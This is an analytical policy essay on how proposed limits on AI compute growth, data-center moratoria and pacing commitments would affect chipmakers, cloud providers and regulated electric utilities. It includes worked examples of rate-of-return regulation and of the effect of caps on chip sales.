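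**Networks.** A large model may not fit on one chip, so inference needs fast links within a small group of chips. Separate groups can serve different customers without exchanging much data, so the links between them can be slower. A training site can therefore run inference well, but its owner has paid for connections that an inference tenant may not need and will not want to pay extra for. The site may also need better network connections to its customers.

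Developers often train models in remote places with plenty of power, because no customer is waiting for each step of the calculation. Distance usually matters little for inference, too. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a data center 1,000 kilometers away adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip, which someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice. Location matters more for live speech, or where a law or a customer requires data to stay in a particular country. Reliability can be a bigger problem. A developer can restart a training run from a saved copy after a power cut, but a bank will complain if its customer service stops, so the data center's owner may have to add backup power.

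A developer that rents machines usually decides what they do. If it owes a minimum payment, it has a strong reason to use spare capacity for inference, because it must pay even for machines that earn nothing. If it has too few customers of its own, it may want to sublet, which may require the provider's permission. A firm minimum protects the provider by making the developer responsible for finding a use for the machines. SpaceX has less protection because Anthropic can leave at 90 days' notice.

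None of these four is likely to leave a modern data center empty for long. The greater risk is that rents would fall if several developers moved large amounts of capacity to inference in the same year and demand for inference did not grow as quickly. Providers with short contracts or unsold capacity would earn less immediately, while those with long contracts would not be affected until renewal.

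Lower rents would also reduce the value of the chips, which matters to lenders who hold them as collateral. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to augment.market's *Anthropic's S-1*. Under the reported terms, Broadcom would protect some of the lenders if the chips were worth less than expected.

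Converting training chips to customer use helps cloud providers more than it helps their suppliers. If a developer needs 200,000 more chips to serve customers, and a growth cap has idled 200,000 that it had meant for training, it can use those instead of buying more. The cloud provider still collects rent on them, but Nvidia loses an order that would eventually have reached TSMC.

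## Electric utilities: profits from building for data centers

A utility that supplies a data center earns much of its profit from the equipment it builds to deliver the electricity. It therefore cares mainly about how many data centers are built in its territory, and who pays if they use less power than their owners promised. It has even less reason than the cloud provider to care whether the chips inside train models or serve customers, since both use electricity.

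### How a regulated utility earns its profit

In most of the United States, only one company delivers electricity to any given address. To keep that company from charging whatever it likes, a state commission sets its prices. The commission starts with the revenue the utility needs for the year:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

Customers repay operating costs, such as wages and fuel, generally without a markup. The profit comes from the last term, the rate base multiplied by the allowed rate of return. The rate base is the money invested in lines, substations and power plants, minus the depreciation customers have already paid. The allowed rate of return covers interest for lenders and profit for shareholders.

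Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on equipment for new data centers and raises half the money from shareholders and half from lenders. If the commission allows a 10% return on equity, shareholders receive $100 million a year (10% of $1 billion). If lenders charge 5% and the equipment lasts 40 years, customers also pay $50 million in interest and $50 million in depreciation. The equipment therefore adds $200 million to the first year's bills, before taxes and running costs.

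Shareholders gain only the difference between the $100 million and what their $1 billion could have earned in other investments of similar risk. That difference is $20 million a year if those investments pay 8%, and nothing if they also pay 10%.

The return also shrinks as the equipment ages. After ten years, customers have repaid $500 million of the $2 billion, and shareholders earn $75 million a year. To increase its profits, a utility has to add equipment faster than its existing equipment depreciates. That was difficult between about 2005 and 2020, when American electricity use hardly grew.

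Selling more electricity can also raise profits until the commission next reviews the utility's prices. Suppose the commission allows $1 billion of revenue and expects sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it sets the price at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility sells 11 billion, it keeps the extra $100 million minus the cost of supplying the additional power. Some states prevent this by adjusting prices whenever sales differ from the forecast. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) accuses some utilities of combining old, low sales figures with updated costs to lock in higher prices.

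### Averch and Johnson on overinvestment

Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, two American economists, argued in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a regulated company has a reason to invest more than it needs to. Their argument applies when the commission allows a higher return than investors require. The company's extra profit is then:

Extra profit = (allowed return − cost of capital) × rate base

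The utility does not control its allowed return or its cost of capital, but it can enlarge its rate base. It may therefore choose a method that needs a lot of equipment even when another would cost customers less.

Suppose demand on hot afternoons is about to exceed what the lines into a city can carry. The utility can build a $500 million line, or it can pay factories and data centers $20 million a year to use less power on those afternoons. On the same terms as before, the line costs customers $50 million in its first year and an average of more than $30 million a year over its life. The payments are cheaper, but shareholders earn $25 million from the line in its first year and nothing from the payments, which are an operating cost.

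Economists have disagreed about how often utilities behave this way. In separate 1974 studies of American power companies, Robert Spann and Léon Courville found signs of overinvestment. William Boyes looked for the same effect in 1976 and did not find it. Paul Joskow suggested in 1974 that the effect might be weak because commissions set prices and often left them alone until a utility asked for an increase, rather than holding utilities to a fixed return each year. A utility that cut its costs in the meantime could keep the savings.

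More recent work supports the theory. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis found that allowed returns had not fallen as far as the cost of capital since the 1980s, and that utilities with higher allowed returns invested more. In *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, Martucci (2026) reports that some people trying to discourage speculative data center projects also name the utility profit model as a complication.

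But building can be risky for shareholders. Commissions can reject a project. North Carolina's turned down Duke Energy's request for a gas turbine in September 2026 because of its cost and uncertain need, according to Utility Dive's *FERC rejects ComEd’s data center cancellation* (2026). A utility can lose much more if it has already started building. Public Service Company of New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 after the cost of its Seabrook nuclear plant soared and state law kept it from charging customers for the plant until it was running.

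A utility can profit from AI without overinvesting. If data centers need $2 billion of new lines and the commission approves them, shareholders earn their return on that investment. Averch and Johnson's theory matters more when a data center could make new equipment unnecessary by using less power at times of peak demand, because the utility may prefer to build anyway.

### Independent power producers

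Independent power producers, such as Vistra and Constellation, own power plants, but no commission approves a return on them. They sell electricity at market prices and keep the profit or bear the loss. Some parent companies own both a regulated utility and an independent power producer.

These producers profit from a shortage of power. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The price rose from $28 to $269 per megawatt-day in its 2024 auction, according to the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC. For the owner of a 1,000-megawatt plant whose full capacity counted, yearly income from the auction would have risen from about $10 million to $98 million without any new construction.

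According to an analysis quoted by the industry site Energy Central, conditions in this market are "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers". Those additions include data centers that do not exist yet, because PJM bases its auctions on forecasts of demand. A construction moratorium that lowered the forecast could therefore reduce a producer's income before any data center closed.

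A regulated utility that buys its power at auction usually passes the price on to customers and makes no profit on it. High prices can even hurt the utility, because its name is on the bill. Regulated utilities and independent producers would also disagree about limits on new power plants. A rule that blocked new plants would take away projects a regulated utility could have added to its rate base, while an independent producer with existing plants might profit more because power would be scarcer.

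### How much utilities plan to build

In 2025 the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association of investor-owned electric companies, expected its members to invest more than $1.1 trillion from 2025 through 2029. That total covers all their work, including repairs to old lines and protection against storms. According to estimates from 2025, data centers account for nearly half of the projected five-year growth in American electricity demand.

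American data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, drew about 64.4 gigawatts from the grid in 2025, 25% more than a year earlier and nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). EPRI, a research institute funded largely by the power industry, projects that data centers will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%.

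EPRI's wide range shows how uncertain the growth is, and its projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024. According to a report quoted by Egan in December 2025, data center growth was unlikely to require much more than 65 gigawatts through 2030, and forecasts filed with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) overstated the growth by 40%. At that rate, utilities that trusted the forecasts would plan for about 91 gigawatts, and about 26 gigawatts of that would have no customer.

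### The 191 gigawatts at risk after the midterms

Opposition to data centers spread quickly in 2026. By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Several candidates for governor won in November after promising a pause.

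The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that the midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned data center capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The figure covers capacity exposed to new policies and is not a forecast of cancellations.

Such figures depend heavily on what the analyst includes. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, used a project tracker run by the data firm Cleanview and counted 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause. Another 69.2 gigawatts were in states where the winner of the governor's race wanted to change tax breaks or other rules but had not backed a pause. Orennia's total falls between the 158.6 gigawatts in the first group and the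 227.8 gigawatts in both groups combined.

The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* listed 12 states where the winning or leading candidate had called for a pause, three more than Thomas did. Some of the difference may come from undecided races or different definitions of a pause.

All three of Orennia's main states elected a governor who wants to stop some construction, but the utilities there have different things to lose:

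| State | Planned capacity in Thomas's count | What the new governor promised | What regulated utilities mostly build there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 GW | A moratorium on new data centers and approvals until the state passes new laws | Lines and substations |
| Ohio | 21.9 GW | A moratorium until data centers meet conditions such as bringing their own energy | Lines and substations |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | A pause on all new construction | Power plants, lines and substations |

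In most of Texas and Ohio, independent producers own the power plants, so in a pause they would lose sales, while the regulated utilities would mainly lose investment in new power lines. Georgia Power could lose investment in both plants and lines. Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on the commission that sets the terms Georgia Power offers data centers.

The governors may not get everything they promised. Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio, and Thomas expects pauses and new rules rather than permanent bans. He also thinks the 56.7 gigawatts under construction nationwide are at less risk, because the pledges concern new projects.

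Many of the planned data centers were already years away. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of which developers have not started building. At that pace, Orennia's 191 gigawatts would take about three years to build. A one-year pause might delay much of this capacity but eliminate little of it, especially for projects that would have waited for a grid connection anyway.

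### New York's pause and the federal moratorium bill

New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in July 2026 (Axios, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*, 2026). It lasts a year (SAN, *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*). Legislators had been working on a bill requiring large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. They have set it aside during the moratorium (Burns, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, 2026).

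Suppose a New York utility planned to spend its $2 billion next year on connections for new data centers. A one-year pause would delay the $100 million annual return by a year, and the utility could use the time for other projects. If it had already spent the money, it would have to persuade the commission that existing customers should pay for equipment they did not yet need.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a longer federal moratorium, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. The bill would immediately stop construction of new data centers and expansion of existing ones, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

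The federal moratorium would end only once Congress passed laws ensuring that AI is safe, workers share in its economic gains, and it does not raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment. Congress could take years to agree on these laws, so utilities could not plan around an end date. The act would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without equivalent laws.

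When the sponsors announced the bill, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats have since won control of both chambers, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. President Trump also calls data centers "tremendous WINS" for the places that get them.

If New York imposed a moratorium, Nvidia could still sell its chips in Texas, but a New York utility could not follow its customers there because its service area is fixed. The utility would lose business that a utility in another state might gain. Under a federal moratorium, nearly all utilities would lose future projects, which should make it easier for their trade association to agree on a position.

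The Edison Electric Institute's public statements favor data center growth. In March 2025, a year before the federal moratorium proposal, the institute told the White House that its members were committed to grid investments that support AI and data centers (Edison Electric Institute, 2025). In July 2026 its chief executive, Drew Maloney, said that responsibly connecting data centers creates "win-wins in our communities". He was responding to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which utilities, developers and state leaders promised that data centers would not raise other customers' bills.

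The White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) collects similar remarks that several utilities made that day. Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, said growth should protect "rate stability and reliability". Ben Wilson, president of National Grid, which serves much of upstate New York, said, "The choice is not between growth and customer protection. We need both."

These statements show that the companies welcome data centers on terms that protect other customers. None of them mentions a moratorium, so they are not evidence that EEI or any of these utilities opposes New York's pause or the federal bill. A utility that wants to grow over the next ten years could still welcome a one-year pause to plan for that growth.

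### Reasons to want fewer data centers, or slower ones

Regulated utilities have several reasons to be careful about growth. Researchers at the Belfer Center describe them as risk-averse and more concerned with reliability and protecting customers than technology companies are. *Data Center Squeeze* (Price, 2025) reports that the consultancy Capstone expected utilities to help defeat a federal policy that would have connected large customers faster. Though only a forecast, this suggests that utilities do not always want more customers as soon as possible.

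The most serious financial risk is that data centers close before the equipment built for them is paid off. Suppose the data centers served by the $2 billion of new equipment close after five years, when customers have repaid $250 million and $1.75 billion remains in the rate base. If nobody else needs the equipment and the commission lets the utility keep charging for it, the other customers pay about $181 million in the next year for depreciation, interest and the shareholders' return. With one million customers, that is about $15 a month each.

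The commission might instead decide that customers should not pay for idle equipment. Shareholders would then lose their return, by then $87.5 million a year, and perhaps much of the money they invested. According to an article in Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, a sudden fall in investors' enthusiasm for AI could strand energy projects in this way, along with the data centers. A federal moratorium would pose less of this risk to equipment serving data centers already in operation, since they could keep running.

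Many requests for power also come from projects that may never be built. A developer may request power for a single project from several utilities, then build wherever it can connect soonest. Texas's main grid operator faced an estimated 474 gigawatts of connection requests in August 2026, more than seven times what all American data centers drew from the grid in 2025. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called for an audit of the data centers in the queue, and the operator delayed its review (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

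Developers can also request power while putting up very little money. In Illinois, a developer backed plans for a $20 billion, 1.8-gigawatt data center with a letter of credit for $1. The utility ComEd tried to cancel the contract, but FERC rejected the cancellation in September, Utility Dive reports. ComEd evidently did not want to keep this customer on any terms, even though a project of that size could have justified a lot of new equipment.

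Customers are also angry about their bills. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* describes a poll in which more than seven in ten Americans opposed new data centers near their homes, up from just over four in ten the previous fall. More than half largely blamed data centers for rising electricity costs. Experts expect demand growth to add as much as $14–37 a month to household bills in Virginia by 2040, before inflation, according to *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper.

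That anger can lose a utility a few projects and also reduce its profits on the assets it already owns. Suppose the utility already has a rate base of $20 billion, half of it equity. If angry voters elect commissioners who cut the allowed return from 10% to 9.5%, shareholders lose $50 million a year, which is half of what they earn on the $2 billion of new equipment.

A data center can be ready before the power plants it needs. According to ADNOC, PJM expected to have enough power for a normal summer peak but warned that reserves might fall short in extreme conditions. A utility gets little credit for connecting a data center early if households lose power in a heat wave.

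### Large-load tariffs and the House ratepayer bill

Regulators and utilities have addressed several of these problems with large-load tariffs, which set special prices and contract terms for customers that use a lot of power. A tariff may require a long contract, a minimum monthly payment, a deposit, or a fee for leaving early. These terms discourage speculative requests and protect other customers if a data center closes.

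In 2025, Ohio's regulators approved one of the best-known tariffs. It requires new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, according to the company. The drop suggests many developers had not been sure they needed the power.

A developer that reserves 500 megawatts under these terms but uses only 250 still has to pay for 425, so the utility can cover most of its costs without charging households more. The arrangement resembles the minimum payments that Anthropic owes its cloud providers, and it works only as long as the customer can pay.

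ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, argues in *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won't Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* (2026) that such contracts can protect households without a moratorium. It also mentions developers that bring their own power, and companies such as Microsoft that have promised to keep other customers from paying for their expansion. The argument is reasonable for costs that a contract can assign to one customer, but weaker for wholesale prices, because a large new buyer can raise the price for everyone in the market even if it pays its full bill.

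A utility earns a return on a data center's substation if it finances the substation and the data center repays it through monthly charges over 20 years. If the data center pays in advance, the utility normally cannot count that money in its rate base and earns no return on it. The utility loses an even larger investment when a data center builds its own power plant. Utilities should therefore prefer tariffs with guaranteed monthly payments to a rule that makes developers build everything themselves.

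The House passed a ratepayer protection bill on 16 September 2026. As of June, the bill would have required states to consider a federal standard making large customers pay 100% of the cost of new power plants and transmission upgrades, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. State regulators could still have rejected the standard.

Google and Microsoft supported the bill, and the Data Center Coalition, their industry's trade association, backed its approach. Their support is probably weak evidence of whether they would accept stricter limits, since the bill leaves the decision to the states and does not restrict how much anyone may build. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way as more states adopt large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center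 cost shifts*).

Utilities have been positive about similar measures. PPL, which owns utilities in Pennsylvania and other states, told the White House it was an early adopter of enforceable tariffs for large customers, and Oklahoma Gas & Electric pointed to a tariff it had proposed. These rules could let both companies serve more data centers with less risk that their other customers or their shareholders would have to pay for unused equipment.

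### A utility's exposure to a limit on training

Limits on building data centers or on the power they use would affect a utility directly, while a limit on training would affect it only through its customers' decisions about what to run and where to build.

If a growth cap made the tenant of the data center that has reserved 500 megawatts switch some chips from training to inference, the site might use power less evenly over the day, since customers send fewer requests at night. The utility would still have the same lines in its rate base and collect at least the minimum payment. It might prefer some inference work, because a developer can move requests to another site for an hour when the local grid is short of power, but can't easily move a large training run partway through.

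By contrast, a rule that held the same site to 300 megawatts would immediately reduce the utility's sales, and a contract might excuse the developer from its minimum payment if the law prevented it from using the power. The effect of a cap on total compute would fall somewhere in between, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. Power use could fall under a cap on operations, but could rise under a cap on the number of chips if each new chip drew more power.

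The indirect risk to utilities from a growth cap lies mostly in unbuilt data centers. If a developer canceled its next training site, the local utility would lose the chance to invest in lines and perhaps a power plant, but it would lose nothing if the developer built the site for inference instead. Nobody knows how many sites developers would cancel and how many they would build for inference, though frontier R&D probably used less than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

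The risk would also vary widely among utilities. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers that rent space to other companies, so the utilities there serve many tenants with different uses for their machines. A utility that has built a power plant for one remote training campus depends on a single developer's plans and could have trouble finding another customer of that size nearby.

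## What a cap on compute growth would cost each kind of firm

A chip designer earns money when a customer adds machines, so its sales depend on growth in compute. Cloud and electricity sales depend on the total compute in use, because cloud providers and utilities earn money for as long as the machines run.

A cap on compute growth would cost chipmakers a larger share of their sales than it would cost cloud providers or utilities, and chipmakers would feel the loss sooner. This is because of what economists call the accelerator effect. Suppose a company runs 100 chips in one year, 200 in the next and 300 in the year after, buying 100 chips in each of the last two years. If it then grows only to 350, it is using more chips than ever but buying half as many as the year before.

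### Two years under a cap

This example uses illustrative figures and assumes that no chips wear out, to keep the arithmetic simple. The world has 100 units of AI compute, of which 20 train frontier models and 80 do everything else. The compute used for frontier training triples every year, and the compute used for everything else doubles.

Without a limit, training compute grows from 20 units to 60 and then 180, while other uses grow from 80 to 160 and then 320. Total compute is 220 units after one year and 500 after two, so customers add 280 units in the second year. A cap that lets training compute grow by a factor of 1.5 a year holds it to 30 units and then 45. A cap on total compute with the same factor holds the total to 150 units and then 225.

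| | Compute in use after two years | Compute added in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | 280 |
| Growth cap on training | 365 | 175 |
| Growth cap, if other uses absorb half the lost training | 432.5 | 227.5 |
| Total compute cap | 225 | 75 |

The growth cap reduces additions of compute by a larger percentage than compute in use. In the first year, additions fall by 25%, from 120 units to 90, while compute in use falls by 14%. In the second year, additions fall by 37.5% and compute in use by 27%.

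The third row shows the losses if developers or their customers find other uses for some of the compute. By the second year, training uses 135 fewer units than it would have without the cap. If other uses take up half of those units, chipmakers lose 19% of their second-year sales and cloud providers lose 13.5% of their business.

Chip sales keep growing under the growth cap, from 90 units in the first year to 175 in the second, so a chip designer would lose only relative to its plans. The total compute cap is much harsher. Customers would add 50 units in its first year and 75 in its second, compared with about 53 in the year before the cap if compute had been growing at the same rates. A supplier that had built factories for 280 units would have a lot of idle machinery.

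Sales of replacement chips would make the percentage loss smaller, because customers would need to replace worn-out chips with or without a cap. If they replaced 20 units in the second year, the growth cap would reduce chip sales by 35% instead of 37.5%. The table measures computing power, not dollars or electricity. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar and per watt, so in every row, revenue and power use would grow more slowly than the table suggests.

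The result depends heavily on how much other uses grow. If they took up all the compute that the cap kept from training, chipmakers would lose nothing. But if slower progress in models weakened customer demand, other uses might grow by a factor of 1.8 a year instead of 2. Second-year additions would then be 130 units, 54% less than without a cap.

There is some evidence that developers could use spare chips to serve customers. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). It could probably have used freed training chips immediately. But in the example, other uses would have to absorb 15 extra units in the first year and 67.5 in the second. A shortage in one month, after the launch of a popular model, is weak evidence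 that demand could grow that quickly.

### How much compute the cap would cover

The example assumes that frontier training takes 20% of the world's AI compute. The real share depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that all frontier R&D took less than 25% if the five largest developers divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2025. It could have been as high as 30% if they all spent about 60% of their compute budgets on R&D, as Anthropic did.

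Final training runs take far less compute. At OpenAI they accounted for about a tenth of R&D compute spending in 2024, which suggests they use no more than about 2.5% of the world total. In a rougher estimate, however, Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) calculates that OpenAI needs around 10^27 operations a year to answer prompts, which is close to what it takes to train one state-of-the-art model. Bornstein and Bedi consider the figure for prompts conservative.

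The next table repeats the calculation with different starting shares but the same growth rates. It assumes that other uses absorb none of the lost training.

| What the growth cap covers | Share of compute at the start | Loss of compute in use after two years | Loss of second-year chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 2.5% | 4% | 6% |
| All frontier R&D, if its share is small | 10% | 15% | 22% |
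| The original example | 20% | 27% | 37.5% |
| All frontier R&D, with OpenAI's split | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| All frontier R&D, with Anthropic's split | 30% | 37% | 49% |

The last two rows use upper limits for 2025, but the share may have risen since. The first row probably overstates the loss, because a developer that could not enlarge its final training run could use the same compute for experiments, which a narrow cap would not cover.

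The growth rate matters as much as the share. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows four- to fivefold a year. The cap would cost chipmakers 56% of their second-year sales if the 20 units in the original example quadrupled each year instead of tripling, and 12.5% if they only doubled.

Epoch AI's figure is for individual models, though. A developer's total R&D compute may grow more slowly, because a developer can train a larger model by running its existing chips for longer or by taking them off other experiments. Tripling is a reasonable middle assumption, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

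### Who gains when compute is scarce

The example so far has left out prices. A growth cap would tend to lower chip prices by reducing demand, while a production quota would tend to raise them by making chips scarce.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 chips a year for $10,000 each and spends $2,500 on making each one. Two limits each cut its sales to 80,000:

| | Price per chip | Profit before other costs |
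|---|---|---|
| No limit | $10,000 | $750 million |
| Growth cap on the company's customers | $9,500 | $560 million |
| Production quota, if buyers can easily do without | $11,000 | $680 million |
| Production quota, if buyers badly need the chips | $13,000 | $840 million |

Whether the quota helps the seller depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. A small cut in output raises the seller's revenue if the elasticity is below 1. It raises profit if the elasticity is below 1 divided by the profit margin, which is a higher limit because the seller also saves the cost of making the chips it no longer sells. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, that limit is about 1.33.

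A company that can set its own price would normally have raised it to about the most profitable level already, so a quota would bring no gain. But Nvidia may charge less than it could, for example to discourage customers from designing their own chips. In that case, a quota might raise its profit by forcing prices up. The same could be true of TSMC, which says it avoids charging as much as a shortage would allow.

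Chipmakers would collect the extra profit from the shortage, called scarcity rent, if the government set a quota on chip production. If it capped total compute instead, who collected that profit would depend on who received the right to operate the machines.

Suppose a chip costs a cloud provider $8,000 a year to run, including the return its investors require, and a cap raises the price customers will pay to $12,000. If the government gives the permits to cloud providers, they can charge $12,000 and keep the extra $4,000. If it gives them to developers, cloud providers have to compete for the few customers allowed to use their machines, and the price stays near $8,000. If it auctions them, bidders will offer close to $4,000 per permit, and most of the extra money goes to the public. With one million chips, the choice would determine who receives about $4 billion a year.

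Bornstein and Bedi would like to adapt emissions permits to AI. Emissions markets allocate these permits in several ways. One is grandfathering, which sets a company's allowance at its past emissions multiplied by a factor below 1. A compute growth cap of 50% a year applies the same formula to past compute with a factor of 1.5, so the developer that already trains the most gets the largest allowance.

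Under another method, benchmarking, a company's allowance rises with its output, and the regulator decides only how efficiently it must produce that output. Volume sellers should find this easier to accept, since the total can keep growing. They would probably be less happy that Bornstein and Bedi want to use such a system to reduce the computation that goes into running models for customers, a part of the market that a growth cap would leave alone.

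A growth cap would also make permission to train larger models scarce. Developers would hold that permission, and if the law let them trade it, they could sell unused allowances to each other. Chipmakers, cloud providers and utilities would receive none of the money from those sales.

A chip designer could still earn a scarcity rent under a total cap that counted chips instead of operations, because buyers limited to a fixed number of chips would pay more for the fastest ones and replace old chips sooner. Such a rule might cost Nvidia far less than a cap on total operations, even if both allowed the same amount of compute in the first year.

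### AI Futures' allocation limit

None of the leading proposals made in November 2026 would cap total compute. The most detailed one on how developers use their chips comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Larsen and Dean illustrate their allocation limit with a hypothetical developer that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 64% for capabilities R&D. Under the limit, the share for customers rises to 51% and the share for capabilities R&D falls to 19%. Safety research and systems that check for misuse also receive more compute.

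If this developer rents one million chips, it moves about 320,000 of them to serving customers and continues to rent them all. Its cloud provider and the local utility should see little change. Nvidia might lose some orders at first, because the developer has more than two and a half times as many chips serving customers as before. If customer demand doubled every year, those chips would meet it for about 17 months.

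After that, an allocation limit could even encourage a developer to buy more chips. The limit restricts the share of chips used for capabilities R&D, so a developer can use more chips for that R&D if it also adds chips for other uses. To return to 640,000 chips for capabilities R&D under a 20% limit, the developer would need 3.2 million chips in total. Few companies could afford this unless customers paid for most of the other 80%, but a company that sells chips in volume would have a strong incentive to help developers try.

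Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. Such a limit could therefore be severe for developers and still cost volume sellers very little. In an earlier set of options from the same group, Lifland and colleagues go further, suggesting that developers could temporarily stop improving their models by using all of their compute to serve customers. Cloud providers could still collect rent on every chip if developers found enough customers to pay for them.

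The limit would also be easy to reverse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) acknowledge in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the limit leaves a "compute overhang", meaning that developers could quickly move their chips back to capabilities R&D and make a sudden burst of progress. This is a weakness if the aim is a lasting slowdown, but it is attractive to suppliers because the chips stay in place and someone continues to pay for them.

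Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, classes proposals like these as "input limits" and thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. He notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move compute from R&D to inference. He also warns that input limits are easy to game. A developer might sell its models cheaply to a partner that does research on its behalf. If regulators tightened the rules on who counts as a customer in response, cloud providers might have to report what their tenants were doing.

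### Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

He proposes a legal speed limit in the form of a 60-to-90-day wait, according to Parekh. According to a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

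During the 14-day wait, Anthropic can continue its research with older models, and the rule does not stop it from selling access to the new model. Its chips need not stand idle, and its minimum payments to Google and Amazon do not change. Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop rather than slow down, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Because the rule restricts so little, it also gives volume sellers little to worry about.

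Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. A delay like this could leave a large training site underused for a few weeks, but the developer would still pay for the unused capacity if its rental contract required it.

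Nvidia could lose much more from another part of Amodei's program. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei supports the three export bills in the new defense bill, including the one that would stop Blackwell sales to China.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended measuring this by tracking perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores meaning better prediction (Pachocki, 2026).

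Pachocki reports the logarithm of the score, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once that logarithm fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects further major changes between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

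A developer that reached a limit on pretraining could still buy any number of chips and use them to serve more customers or to train its models further by other methods. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, argued on 4 December that a cap on pretraining alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, The Rupture Brief reports. As evidence he cited OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same pretraining score. Anthropic's internal capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5, so the improvement came from later training.

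Larsen and colleagues agree that later training might be enough to produce an AI system better than any human researcher. They also think developers could game a perplexity limit. If they are right, demand for training chips could stay high under OpenAI's limit, because reinforcement learning requires developers to run their models many times.

Even so, a capability limit could worry chipmakers more in the long run than a two-week wait. A growth cap lets developers enlarge their training by a known amount each year, but under a capability limit they might have little reason to build a bigger pretraining site until researchers reached the safety milestone, and nobody could say when that would be. TSMC has to plan its plants years ahead, so it would find such a limit hard to prepare for.

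### The California bill

Senator Becker's California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the closest thing to a compute limit before an American legislature. It is still a proposal, and the legislature will begin its session in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

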